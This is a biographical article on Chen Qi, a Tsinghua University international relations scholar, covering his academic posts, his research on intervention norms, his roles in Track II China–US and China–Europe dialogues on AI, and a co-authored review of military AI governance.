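# Chen Qi: career, research and work on AI and international security

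## Education, university posts and research on international relations

Chen Qi (陈琪) is a Chinese scholar of international relations and a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing. He studies relations between China and the United States, international organisations and global governance. He is also a deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a think tank, and has co-written articles on AI and international security.

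Chen ran a Track II dialogue between Chinese and American scholars, according to *Chen Qi*, a staff profile from the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. A Track II dialogue is a series of unofficial talks between experts and former officials of different countries. Around 2009, long before he wrote about AI, Chen mainly researched international norms about when one state may interfere in another. International norms are shared expectations about how states should behave, whether or not they are written into law.

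### Degrees and posts

The fullest record of Chen's education is his profile, *Chen Qi*, on the website of Tsinghua University's School of Social Sciences. He studied international politics as an undergraduate at Peking University from September 1987 to July 1991. He then took a master's degree in the same subject at Renmin University of China, from September 1993 to July 1996, and was a doctoral student at Tsinghua's Institute of International Studies from March 1998 to December 2002. He was a visiting scholar at the Center for International Studies of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2001 and held a similar post in the political science department of the University of Illinois in 2005. Carnegie lists the same three universities and two visits. None of the profiles cover his activities between 1991 and 1993 or between 1996 and 1998.

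Chen is a tenured professor in Tsinghua University's Department of International Relations, according to *CHEN Qi*, a profile on the website of the university's Institute for AI International Governance (AIIG). Neither Tsinghua nor Carnegie gives the year he joined the faculty or received tenure. He may have joined before December 2002, since Chinese universities often employ lecturers who are still finishing their doctorates.

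The department's list of professors, Tsinghua University's *教授* ("Professors"), gives Chen Qi's name in Chinese characters, which confirms which Chen Qi this is. Of the twelve professors listed, Li Bin covers international security and the role of science and technology in international relations, and Wu Riqiang covers arms control, space security and strategic stability between China and the United States. Chen's entry lists China–US relations, international organisations and global governance, but does not mention weapons or technology.

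Chen Qi's profiles are inconsistent, mostly because they come from different years and different translators. Carnegie's page describes him as "currently" vice chair of his department, but it also lists his book on ancient Chinese interstate relations as forthcoming, and that book came out in 2012. Somebody later added that his residency at Carnegie's Beijing centre ended in June 2020, but most of the text is evidently much older, and "currently" probably refers to a time around 2011 or 2012. If so, he was already a professor by then. A younger colleague with a similar name, 陈冲 (Chen Chong), has been a vice chair since October 2023, according to his own curriculum vitae. A department can have more than one vice chair, so this does not prove that Chen Qi has stepped down, but Carnegie's page is poor evidence that he still holds the post.

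The Tsinghua profiles are also out of date. The newest publication on the School of Social Sciences page is from 2017. That page and the AIIG page both still list him as a resident scholar at Carnegie's centre, years after Carnegie recorded his departure.

Chen is associate editor of the Chinese-language journal 国际政治科学, which one Tsinghua page calls *International Political Science* in English and another calls the *Quarterly Journal of International Politics*. At its English-language sister, *The Chinese Journal of International Politics*, Tsinghua lists him as "editor" and Carnegie as "executive editor". Neither title means that he heads the journal. The World Economic Forum's profile of Yan Xuetong, the senior scholar in Chen's department, lists Yan as editor-in-chief.

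The Tsinghua profiles differ only in wording on his other posts, and none of them gives dates for these posts. He chairs the academic committee of a Tsinghua institute that studies the Belt and Road, China's programme of infrastructure investment abroad. *CHEN Qi*, the profile by CISS, Tsinghua University, omits "Belt and Road" and calls it the "Strategic Research Institute". He also sits on the university's teaching committee, is vice chairman of the social sciences branch of the committee that evaluates its degrees, and is secretary general of a national association of political scientists and international relations scholars.

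### The United Nations expert group

The CISS page lists Chen as a member of an expert group of the "National Security Committee of the United Nations", but the United Nations has no such committee. The other two Tsinghua profiles and Carnegie instead name the "Commission on Human Security". Carnegie also gives the dates 2006 to 2008 and calls the group a "partner countries expert group". The CISS version is almost certainly a translation error, and it changes the meaning, since human security is the idea that security policy should protect people as well as states.

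The United Nations Development Programme introduced the idea of human security to the public in its 1994 *Human Development Report*, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, and Japan became its chief sponsor. In a speech, Sadako Ogata, the former UN High Commissioner for Refugees, traced that sponsorship to Prime Minister Keizo Obuchi's address in Hanoi in December 1998 (Ogata, 2006). After the UN Millennium Summit of 2000, where Secretary-General Kofi Annan spoke of "freedom from want" and "freedom from fear", Japan launched a trust fund at the UN and a Commission on Human Security, which Ogata and the economist Amartya Sen led from 2001. Even the phrase "United Nations Commission", which Tsinghua and Carnegie both use, is a little loose, because the commission was independent, although it responded to a call from the Secretary-General.

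The dates raise a further difficulty, because the commission had finished its work before 2006. It issued its report, *Human Security Now*, in 2003. The governments of Japan and Mexico based a workshop in Mexico City on it in February 2006, according to their letter to the Secretary-General (United Nations, *Letter dated 27 March 2006 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2006). Surin Pitsuwan, a Thai politician and former commissioner, spoke of the commission in the past tense that May. In *Expectations for the UNTFHS*, Pitsuwan (2006) described serving on it for a little over two years and then moving to an Advisory Board on Human Security, which, according to the United Nations, exists to carry the commission's recommendations forward. If Carnegie's dates are right, Chen's group belonged to this follow-up period.

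The group may have been the Friends of Human Security, a forum for governments that participants proposed at the Mexico City workshop, but an informal panel of academics attached to the same effort is just as plausible. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan described the forum's purpose as seeking partnership among interested countries, which somewhat resembles the phrase "partner countries". The timing also fits, since the ministry's list of meetings shows that the forum met five times between October 2006 and November 2008. But its members were government representatives, and China was not among the 24 states at the first session, according to the ministry's *Chair's Summary* (2006). The safest description is that Chen advised on the follow-up to the Commission on Human Security in some expert capacity, and that Carnegie is the only source for the years.

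### Research on intervention

Chen began his research on intervention, meaning interference by one state in the affairs of another, while still working on human security. In December 2008 he presented a paper in Singapore called "Reconstructing Norms of Intervention". In 2009 he published two journal articles, one on the concept of intervention and its legitimacy, the other on what he called its normative dimension. The last of these works, the monograph *Theories of Interstate Intervention*, appeared in 2012. China's Ministry of Education and Tsinghua University's Centre for Asian Studies each funded a project on the subject. Tsinghua lists these works without abstracts, which gives little indication of their conclusions.

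Chen's 2009 articles addressed the then-current problem that an intervention can be considered legitimate without being legal. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999, it had no authorisation from the UN Security Council, yet many governments defended the campaign as justified. Two years later an international commission proposed the "responsibility to protect", the doctrine that outside states should act, with military force as a last resort, when a government fails to protect its own people from atrocities. Critics saw the doctrine as a liberal Western construct. As a Chinese scholar asking what makes an intervention legitimate and proposing to "reconstruct" the norms, Chen was joining a debate over who sets them.

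China's government has its own stake in that argument. In *The New Chinese Doctrine of Non-Intervention*, Seppänen and Smith (2025) examined Chinese state practice and recent Chinese legal writing. They argue that China is promoting a new and distinctive version of the doctrine, though international lawyers might be tempted to dismiss Beijing's frequent complaints of Western interference as cynical misreadings of the law. Their article is about the state, not Chen, but it shows why the subject mattered in Beijing.

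Chen's monograph draws on much older evidence. Its subtitle is "practices in the Spring and Autumn period and implications for contemporary China". During that period, from the eighth to the fifth century BCE, the Zhou kings still held formal authority over many states but could no longer control them. Stronger rulers stepped in, calling interstate meetings, punishing offenders and sometimes rescuing smaller neighbours, as Duke Huan of Qi did for the states of Xing and Wei after raiders from the north had overrun them. The period appeals to theorists because it offers a long record of intervention among many states, and of arguments about whether it was right, that is independent of European history.

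Such a record may not bear on the present. The Zhou states shared a ritual order and a nominal overlord, so a duke who invaded a neighbour could claim to act on the king's behalf. Modern states are formally equal and have no authority above them except, in a limited way, the Security Council. The chronicles are also a difficult source because their compilers chose and judged events by their own moral standards. Any lesson for contemporary China has to account for both problems, and a comparison of cases from one culture cannot by itself show that a norm would hold outside it.

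The book goes by two titles in English. The Carnegie Endowment lists it as *Interference among States during Spring and Autumn Period*. The Chinese word 干涉 can mean either "interference" or "intervention", but the two differ in English-language international law because a prohibited intervention normally involves coercion and interference need not.

### Institutions, sea power and innovation

From about 2015 he turned to the question of who leads when states build institutions together. Oriprobe's 2015 contents page for *World Economics and Politics*, a leading Chinese journal, lists a long article by Chen and Guan Chuanjing, "Analysis of Leadership in the Design of International Institutions". Institutional design includes choices such as who may join, how members vote and how easily they can change the rules. One familiar approach explains these choices by the problem the members are trying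 to solve. An analysis based on leadership examines which state proposes the arrangement and bears its costs, and what that state gets in return. The topic was timely because China was then setting up the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, the first large multilateral lender under its leadership.

Two more articles extended the theme to economics. The first, in 2016, was on "rule flows" in international economic governance, and the second, in 2017, was on how leadership adapts as the international economic system changes. He also held a key project of the National Social Science Foundation, China's main public funder of social research, on free trade areas and security relations in the Asia-Pacific.

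His article on naval power, also from 2015, was about the strategic options of a rising state that builds a fleet. Such a state faces a dilemma because ships that protect its trade can also threaten the established sea power, which may respond by building more of its own, as Britain did when Imperial Germany expanded its navy before 1914. In 2014, Chen had written a working paper for Carnegie's Beijing centre on China's first participation in RIMPAC, the large Pacific naval exercise that the United States hosts.

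Much of his other writing was policy commentary of this kind, on Korea, the Philippines, China's neighbourhood diplomacy and UN reform. A smaller group of articles had little to do with foreign policy. One adapted the "multiple streams" model, in which an issue reaches a government's agenda when problems, proposals and politics come together. Chen's version put politics at the centre. Two others dealt with how the Chinese state mobilises people, including to relocate.

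Chen's closest work to technology policy in these years was two projects for the Ministry of Science and Technology. One compared how Chinese and American innovation research institutions operate, and the other studied the science and innovation strategies of the Nordic countries. Tsinghua lists both without dates, on a page whose latest publication is from 2017. The projects show that the ministry was paying him to study how states organise research before he began to write on AI. They show little more, because no article on his publication list is clearly about innovation.

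### The Global Times interview

Chen gave his view of the rivalry between China and the United States in an interview with the *Global Times*, a nationalist newspaper under the Communist Party's *People's Daily*. For the article, *三位国际问题专家接受环球时报专访*, the reporter 陈子帅 (Chen Zishuai) also interviewed Jin Canrong of Renmin University and Wu Xinbo of Fudan University on the same theme. A remark by General Mark Milley, then chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, that the next five years would decide the direction of the relationship prompted the interviews. Chen Qi's answers are available in English on the Substack newsletter csloh, and the opening of the translation matches the Chinese. The interview must date from 2023, because Chen Qi mentions China's Global Civilization Initiative, which Beijing announced that March, and Milley left office at the end of September.

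Wu described a contest in which America, the stronger side, attacks and China defends. Chen, by contrast, said that both countries would use offence and defence, and that there would be no overall verdict on who had won. He said the important thing was which country kept its system vigorous and made fewer mistakes, and that a country that stopped reforming its institutions would fall behind.

He expected Washington to press China through alliances, military deterrence over Taiwan, export controls, efforts to move supply chains out of China, and a campaign to present the rivalry as a struggle over values. On Taiwan, which he called the biggest security challenge between the two countries, he wanted China to combine military struggle with diplomacy to calm its neighbours and the European Union. He advised against spending resources on quarrels about ideology. As would be expected in that newspaper,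 much of this is the standard position of the Chinese government, including his claim that the United States had made peace talks over Ukraine almost impossible by pushing countries to take sides.

Chen's remarks about people and institutions are more original. He called competition for talent the most important element of the rivalry and said the United States did well at it because its universities still draw young people from many countries and supply talent to its research and industry. Chinese universities were climbing the rankings, he said, but China would have to remove institutional obstacles and deal with its brain drain before it could attract talent from around the world. He saw America's weakness as political, because overconfidence in its own system and growing polarisation made it hard to correct failed policies. He cited the Trump administration's trade war as an example.

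In his advice, he discussed technology mainly as a vulnerability and did not mention AI. He said China should break through the high-tech bottlenecks that other countries impose on it and stay open to foreign trade, so that the United States "cannot and dare not 'decouple'".

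## Roles at Tsinghua's policy centres and in unofficial China–US talks

In July 2023, Chen led a delegation to Washington and New York as a deputy director of CISS. By then the centre had been discussing military AI with American experts for almost four years. Chen's own experience of unofficial diplomacy began before that, through a different institution and in talks that have no recorded connection with AI.

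### The Carnegie–Tsinghua Center

Chen was a resident scholar until June 2020 at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center for Global Policy, a joint research centre of the Carnegie Endowment and Tsinghua in Beijing. According to Carnegie's profile of him, he ran a Track II dialogue there on China–US relations and East Asian affairs. Carnegie also credits the dialogue with promoting trust among decision-makers on both sides, a strong claim that comes from the programme's own host. The profile does not list the years in which Chen ran the dialogue or any participants.

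CISS now also holds a Track II dialogue with Carnegie. It may continue Chen's, since the American partner and general subject are the same, but no source links the two and other people lead it. Da Wei, the director of CISS, moderated the September 2024 meeting with Evan Feigenbaum of Carnegie, according to CISS (2024). They chaired another in October 2025 that covered trade, India and groupings such as BRICS, according to CISS (2025). A meeting in April 2025 was entirely about AI, including its spread in developing countries. CISS (2025) names eight chairs, moderators and speakers, but not Chen.

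### Posts at CISS

Tsinghua founded CISS on 7 November 2018. CISS says one of its two objectives is to follow changes in world affairs and offer policy suggestions to decision-makers. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, chaired the centre in its early years.

Chen's first recorded title at the centre is secretary general, which he held on 16 October 2021 when he visited an organisation for historic canal cities in Yangzhou and told its staff about the centre's work (CISS, 2021). The earliest record of him as deputy director is from the American trip, which began on 20 July 2023, so he took the post in the 21 months between. Da Wei was a deputy director in May 2021, according to CISS, and his rise to director may have created the opening. Chen is one of three deputy directors on the centre's management list. The latest dated record of him in the post is from January 2026, when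 CISS (2026) listed him on a field trip to Guangdong.

Most of his work as deputy director concerns China–US relations in general. On the 2023 trip, he and his colleagues held more than ten discussions in nine days, on subjects including trade friction, controls on technology exports, climate change and the war in Ukraine, according to CISS (2023). At the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, they met Ryan Hass, who had led the American team in the centre's AI dialogue. The centre listed the topics of that meeting as how to stabilise relations and the agenda for the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. It did not list AI as a topic there or anywhere else on the trip, though AI may have come up.

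In April 2025, Chen received visitors from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. They discussed trade, Donald Trump's second term, Ukraine and AUKUS, the defence pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, according to CISS (2025), which did not list AI among the topics. On the Guangdong trip, the group visited Huawei, the electric-car maker XPeng and the drone company EHang to see how international relations and the technology industry affect each other.

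Chen also directs Tsinghua's Center for China-US Relations, which is part of the School of Social Sciences. Two of the center's staff travelled with him in 2023.

### The Institute for AI International Governance

AIIG is the only Tsinghua body with AI in its name that lists Chen, and he has no named role in it. His AIIG profile gives his title only as professor and does not list AI among his research fields. The only news link on the page leads to the CISS website.

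Others at the institute do have functions. Xue Lan is its dean, according to Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy. Xiao Qian, another deputy director of CISS, is also a vice dean of AIIG, according to a September 2026 author note from CISS. Chen is most likely an affiliated scholar whose main work is elsewhere in the university. His listing is good evidence that the institute counts him as one of its people, but only weak evidence that he does research there.

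### The dialogue with Brookings

CISS began working on AI in the year it was founded, according to *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* (Xiao and Zhu, 2024). In October 2019, CISS opened a Track II dialogue with Brookings on AI and international security. Fu Ying led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine Corps general and then president of Brookings, led the American side. Two private organisations, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, funded the dialogue.

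The early rounds were about weapons. Fu and Allen (2020) described the talks in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, after three meetings that had been kept confidential until then. The teams discussed which targets should be off limits to AI-enabled weapons, how humans should oversee them, what data militaries may use to train them, and what part the two countries should play in setting international norms. Both sides accepted that the use of such weapons must comply with the laws of war, including the rules that attackers distinguish civilians from military targets and avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Fu thought a worldwide ban was unachievable for the time being. The Chinese team proposed grading weapons on five levels, from semi-automated to fully automated, to clarify what humans must do at each level.

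The teams have met about twice a year. The first meeting was in Beijing, several were by video during the pandemic, and later ones have been in third countries. The talks are unofficial, but both think tanks invite official observers and send summary reports to their governments. R. David Edelman, a former US official on the Brookings side, defended this arrangement in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). He said that experts can explore where policies might overlap while governments keep "total deniability", and that officials rarely have time for such long discussions.

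It is hard to tell how much the unofficial talks have influenced either government. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, the experts agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Xi Jinping and Joe Biden endorsed the same principle in November 2024, but the idea was not unique to these talks, and the accounts of the dialogue come from its organisers.

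Much of the work has gone into a shared glossary. By the centre's count, the Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42, and they reached a "joint interpretation" of 25. According to Brookings, when the teams took up the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, among them "autonomous weapons systems" and "lethality", they compared definitions that each government's agencies had already published and did not try to merge them into common definitions. A year later, each side similarly supplied its own definitions of nine terms about AI risk. Xiao and Zhu conceded that the teams still differed over where autonomy ends and intelligence begins, a distinction that any arms control agreement on autonomous weapons would probably need.

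The dialogue had reached nine rounds by February 2024 and 14 by June 2026, and its subject widened. At the eleventh, in Venice in October 2024, experts discussed catastrophic risks from advanced AI and AI-generated disinformation, CISS (2024) reported. The thirteenth, in Dubai in November 2025, covered how to sort AI risks into tiers, according to CISS (2025). At the fourteenth, in Munich in February 2026, more than 40 team members discussed the misuse of AI by non-state actors and the meaning of "loss of control", according to CISS (2026). On 19 November 2026 the centre hosted experts from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, to discuss AI and biotechnology, according to its events page.

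### Chen's part in the AI talks

One source, CISS's interim report on the Brookings dialogue (2024), does list Chen as a member of the Chinese team. He is second of 17 named members, after Xiao Qian. The two deputy directors come first and the centre's fellows next, so his high place probably reflects rank more than workload. The list also includes Wu Riqiang, the arms control specialist in Chen's department, along with two retired senior colonels and several scholars from other universities. According to the report, a few important members preferred not to be identified.

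No source shows what Chen did on the team or which rounds he attended. The centre's account of the fifth round, on 30 October 2021, names Zhu Qichao of the National University of Defense Technology as the Chinese project lead. It does not mention Chen, who was secretary general of CISS that month. Xiao moderated a session and gave closing remarks in Venice, and Da Wei spoke in Dubai. Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025) presented the dialogue's themes to the public, with Chinese panellists including Dong Ting, a CISS fellow, and Lu Chuanying, a Shanghai scholar on the team.

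These absences prove little, because such reports usually name only the people who chaired or spoke, at meetings of 20 to 40 people. There is stronger evidence from a trip to Geneva in June 2026, for which CISS (2026) listed all seven members of its delegation, and Chen was not among them. The delegation met the Brookings team between rounds of the dialogue, and Xiao presented the dialogue at a United Nations conference.

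His clearest role in any AI talks was in a separate series with Europeans. CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss-based mediation organisation, held four meetings on AI and international security in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). At the fourth, in Munich on 12 February 2025, Chen and Linda van der Horst of the Centre opened the day by reviewing the three earlier rounds, and both spoke again at the close. More than 30 scholars discussed AI in current wars, safety standards and confidence-building measures, which are steps rivals take to reduce mistrust, such as sharing information. CISS's *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) does not report Chen's own opinions on these subjects. He took part as a host, which a deputy director can do without being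 a specialist.

The twelfth round with Brookings began in Munich the next day, 13 February. Chen was on the Chinese team and already in the city, so he may well have stayed for it, although no source confirms it.

### Who wrote the 2026 reports

CISS published two collections of essays on AI in the first half of 2026, neither of which includes an essay signed by Chen. The March collection, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* ("Misuse of AI by Non-State Actors and Its Impact on International Security"), is by Lu Chuanying, Xiao Qian, Sun Chenghao, Li Qiang, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng. The June collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, is by Xiao, Sun, Lu, Qi and Dong Ting.

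Other people wrote the signed essays in these collections, so the essays' arguments for the centre's positions on AI should not be quoted as Chen's views. His absence does not show that he had left the project. The 2024 team list named 17 people, including all seven essay writers, so Chen was one of ten members who wrote none of the essays. He could have helped to plan or review them, or to draft the unsigned introductions. Lack of background is an unlikely explanation for his absence, because he had co-written articles on AI in earlier years.

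### Sequence of roles

The Brookings dialogue had already gone through two rounds when Chen left the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center, and his first recorded title at CISS dates from two years after the dialogue began. The record contains no evidence that he helped to start it.

| Date | Chen Qi | AI work at CISS |
|---|---|---|
| Until June 2020 | Resident scholar at the Carnegie–Tsinghua Center; runs its US–China Track II dialogue (start date unknown) | Takes up AI in 2018; first rounds with Brookings in Beijing (October 2019) and Munich (February 2020) |
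| October 2021 | Secretary general of CISS | Fifth round, by video |
| July 2023 | Deputy director by this date; leads the visit to American think tanks | Dialogue continues; ninth round follows in February 2024 |
| April 2024 | Named on the Chinese team for the Brookings dialogue | Interim report on the first nine rounds |
| February 2025 | Opens and closes the fourth China–Europe dialogue in Munich | Twelfth round with Brookings, in the same city, starting the next day |
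| January 2026 | Still deputy director; visits technology companies in Guangdong | Fourteenth round follows in Munich in February |
| March–June 2026 | Not among the authors of the two essay collections or on the Geneva delegation | Essay collections in March and June; meeting with Brookings in Geneva |

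## Writing on AI and international security

Chen has three known publications on AI, all co-written with Zhu Rongsheng, a researcher at CISS. Chen is first author of the two earlier ones, a report and a short magazine article. The third, a 2023 literature review, is by far the most detailed source, but he is third of four authors, and Zhu had already made several of its arguments in a paper of his own.

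### The first publications

The report is part of a CISS research series. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Escaping the Trap of Nuclear Analogies"), credit it to Chen and Zhu and date it to 2019. CISS's English entry for the report, *Uncertainties* (2020), gives the date 21 February 2020 and no author. Its one-sentence summary is that scientists generally thought AI was still "weak AI", able to handle only a particular task or problem.

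The magazine article, "为何担心人工智能冲击国际安全" ("Why Worry about AI's Impact on International Security"), came out in 2020 in *People's Tribune*, which belongs to the *People's Daily*. It is probably a shorter version of the report, since it is four pages long and its title is the report's subtitle.

Other scholars' citations show a little of what both contain. Su and Jia quote the report's remark that in international security "uncertainty is the norm" and certainty is scarce. This calm remark is the closest thing on record to Chen's own view of AI. The 2023 review cites the magazine article only for the point that a country that fears AI will help an enemy find its nuclear missiles may attack the enemy's sensors or try to deceive them, for instance with AI-generated fakes.

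### Who wrote the 2023 review

*International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2023) surveys the debate over military AI. Chen Qi, who gave CISS as his affiliation, wrote it with Zhu, Feng Ziwen of the City University of Macau, and Chen Jin of Tsinghua's School of Economics and Management. It was published in 中国科技论坛, a Chinese journal of science and technology policy, which received the manuscript in April 2022, seven months before the release of ChatGPT.

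The project was probably Zhu's, since the National Social Science Foundation grant that funded the review also funded a 2023 CISS report by Zhu and Su Shi, without Chen. *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* ("Trends and New Developments in Global AI Security Governance") is more critical than the review, and accuses developed countries in America and Europe of using non-binding rules on AI to build up their own advantages. Chen has no known later publications on AI.

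The review states that it sorts existing opinions and does not build a theory, so most of it describes other people's views. Its own views appear mainly at the ends of sections and in the conclusion.

### Four views of military AI

Some of the writers they survey expect AI to cause an arms race. The superpowers competed over numbers of warheads in the nuclear age, but with AI they compete for a technical lead. Because the technology changes quickly, a country that falls behind may fear for its survival. Drones gave Azerbaijan the upper hand in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh after its ground attack stalled, which the review cites as an example of what could tempt others into the race. Governments in such a race may also relax their safety limits and deploy systems without testing them properly.

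More cautious writers describe a security dilemma: when one state acts to protect itself, others feel less safe and arm in response, even if nobody wants a war. AI makes the dilemma worse because the same software can have civilian and military uses, so neither side can tell how much advantage the other has gained. In their view, the United States sees China's progress in AI as a threat, and China believes it must move faster to withstand American restrictions.

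Another group worries about crisis stability, which exists when neither side in a confrontation has a reason to strike first. Strategic stability combines this with arms-race stability, which exists when neither side has a reason to build more weapons. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025) use the same division in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The Impact of American Military AI on China–US Strategic Stability") and argue that American military AI damages both.

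Crisis stability depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. If AI could find and track a country's missiles well enough to destroy them, that country might fire first. AI could also give its users wrong information, because its training data may be biased or corrupted by an enemy, and commanders who trust it too much may take bigger risks. Other experts think AI could calm a crisis by improving leaders' intelligence about what the other side intends and helping them monitor whether it is keeping its agreements.

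In 2019 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that humans would keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Zhu and colleagues do not find such assurances very credible, because they leave out AI upgrades to aircraft that can carry nuclear bombs. Their example is the B-2 bomber, on which the US Air Force was using AI to improve targeting and coordination with accompanying drones.

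They have found a gap, since a promise about who orders a launch does not cover the software in the bomber. But they do not examine China's forces in the same way. In *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, Su and Yuan (2023) quote Chinese analysts discussing AI for nuclear early warning, for command systems and for launchers that could act more autonomously. Su and Yuan also judge China unlikely to propose any rule restricting the development of military AI.

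The criticism of Washington also cannot safely be quoted as Chen's. Zhu published it alone, in almost the same words and with the same B-2 example, in *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨* ("The Challenges of Militarised AI and a Joint China–US Response", 2021), fifteen months before Chen put his name to it in 2023.

The review then turns to rivalry between the great powers. AI could shift the balance of economic as well as military power, and American officials were openly planning to keep their lead and write the rules with allies. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in 2019 of two separate worlds, each with its own currency, internet and AI. Others argue that China and the United States depend on each other too much for separation to make sense. One study cited in the review found that American researchers would publish far less if Washington cut scientific ties with China. The review sides with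 the critics of separation and argues that treating AI as a zero-sum contest will split the world.

The fourth view is that people overrate the danger, because armed forces will not use a technology they do not trust. In an American example from 2019, applying to use an AI system took two weeks, but sharing the data needed for approval took six months. Other departments then needed six months to a year to let it run on their platforms, and software updates added several more months. Zhu and colleagues accept that such delays weaken the case that AI is upsetting strategic stability, though this example is from peacetime bureaucracy and an army at war might move much faster. Zhu and colleagues also point out that nearly everyone in the debate argues from theory, with little evidence of what AI has done in practice.

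### Three routes to rules

The review describes three ways in which rules for military AI might develop. One is arms control, in which states would restrain themselves or each other. The American analyst Greg Allen pointed to 1969, when the United States gave up offensive biological weapons because its nuclear arsenal was enough to deter an attack. Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer, two German scholars, suggested a treaty, a non-binding code of conduct or a deal between the major powers on particular weapons, and thought that states could pursue all three together. Another proposal would permit defensive autonomous weapons but ban offensive ones, using range, ammunition and degree of autonomy to tell them apart.

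Campaign groups want a complete ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a further human decision. Seven non-governmental organisations founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2012, and according to the review it had grown to 151 organisations in 63 countries. Governments have discussed these weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers.

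Technical experts can also refuse to build weapons. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video for the Pentagon, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Zhu and colleagues expected nationalism and money to divide the experts. In February 2025 Google dropped a promise not to develop AI for weapons, which fits that forecast.

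The review predicts that none of these routes will dominate in the short term, because each group depends on others that it cannot control. Campaigners need governments to sign a ban, and governments need private companies to develop the technology. Some researchers work on national weapons programmes, while others help the campaign against them. Arms controllers and campaigners also share the aim of stopping AI from upsetting strategic stability. The review expects the rules that states finally accept to depend on a contest between power politics and moral politics. This forecast is sensible but hard to prove wrong, because almost any mixture of treaties, principles and company policies would fit it. It is the part of the review closest to Chen's earlier research on norms of intervention.

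### Why landmines are a doubtful model

Several founders of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had helped to win the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines and hoped to repeat that success, but Zhu and colleagues doubt that they can. A landmine is a definite object, but governments still disagree about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, so it would be unclear which technology a ban required them to give up. Autonomous weapons are also harder to renounce because they are more useful to armies than mines are. Finally, the campaign against them has no evidence of a humanitarian disaster comparable to the casualty figures and photographs of people who had lost limbs that campaigners against mines could show.

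China's official position shows how much the definition matters. According to an English glossary from CISS, China regards an autonomous weapon as "unacceptable" if it has at least these five characteristics: it is lethal, it operates without any human control for its entire mission, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it can evolve beyond what people expect of it. Few militaries would want a weapon like that, so a ban on these terms would restrict them very little.

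The landmine treaty also supports the paper's point about military usefulness. China, Russia and the United States never joined it, and in 2025 Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states, which all border Russia, gave notice that they would leave. But the paper omits a procedural lesson from the 1990s campaign, when supporters of the ban left the UN's consensus-based talks and negotiated the treaty among willing countries. A similar group could do the same for autonomous weapons, although the countries most likely to build them might stay out.

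### The dam example

Zhu and colleagues suggest that governments could agree on rules for specific situations without first settling what an autonomous weapon is. Their example is an AI weapon that attacks troops stationed near a dam. The troops are a lawful target, and the weapon may identify them correctly, which satisfies the rule that attackers must distinguish soldiers from civilians. It may also detect few civilians nearby and calculate that the expected harm is proportionate to the military gain. But if the strike breaks the dam, the flood can kill people far downstream who were not included in that calculation.

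A rule for this situation might forbid AI weapons from attacking anything within a certain distance of a large dam unless a human has approved the strike. Diplomats could agree on the distance more easily than on the meaning of autonomy. The method's weakness is that any list of situations will leave some out.

International law already covers part of this case. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions protects dams and forbids attacks on nearby military targets if the attacks could release the water and cause severe civilian losses. China is a party to the protocol, but the United States is not. AI raises the further questions of whether a machine can predict the flood and who is responsible if it does not.

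The authors raise a harder problem with verification. A state could secretly corrupt an enemy's data or label its own military buildings as civilian so that AI weapons would not attack them. Governments could make these tactics illegal, but the authors do not know how anyone would detect them.

### The proposals and what governments did

The review ends by proposing that China and the United States hold government talks on AI, and it suggests an agreement not to hand command and control of nuclear weapons to AI as one possible topic. Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which leaders receive warnings, make decisions and send orders to their forces.

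Both governments later did something similar. According to Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, they held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, fourteen months after the review came out. The Xi–Biden statement on human control of nuclear weapons followed in November 2024. After Xi met Donald Trump in Busan in 2025, both sides said they would continue to cooperate on AI, and in May 2026 they agreed to hold talks on it. Progress has been slow, as Sun mentions no second round of the Geneva talks in the two years after the first.

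Neither proposal was new, so the timing does not show that the review influenced anyone. In 2021 Zhu had called for official exchanges on military AI and wanted states to show restraint over AI in nuclear weapons. That year an American government commission on AI also urged Washington to seek a commitment from China and Russia that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Su and Yuan found a general consensus among Chinese policy experts, academics and some military officers that AI should only assist in strategic command and that humans should make the final decision. Any influence could also have come through CISS's own dialogue with Brookings.

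The Xi–Biden statement is also narrower than the pledge in the review, at least if the pledge means keeping AI out of the whole command system. In a 2025 article for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, Alex Lewis Richter explained that AI can do much in that system while people still make the decisions. For example, it could process early-warning data and draw up options for a commander. A leader with only minutes to respond might then depend on AI analysis to determine whether missiles were coming, which the statement would allow.

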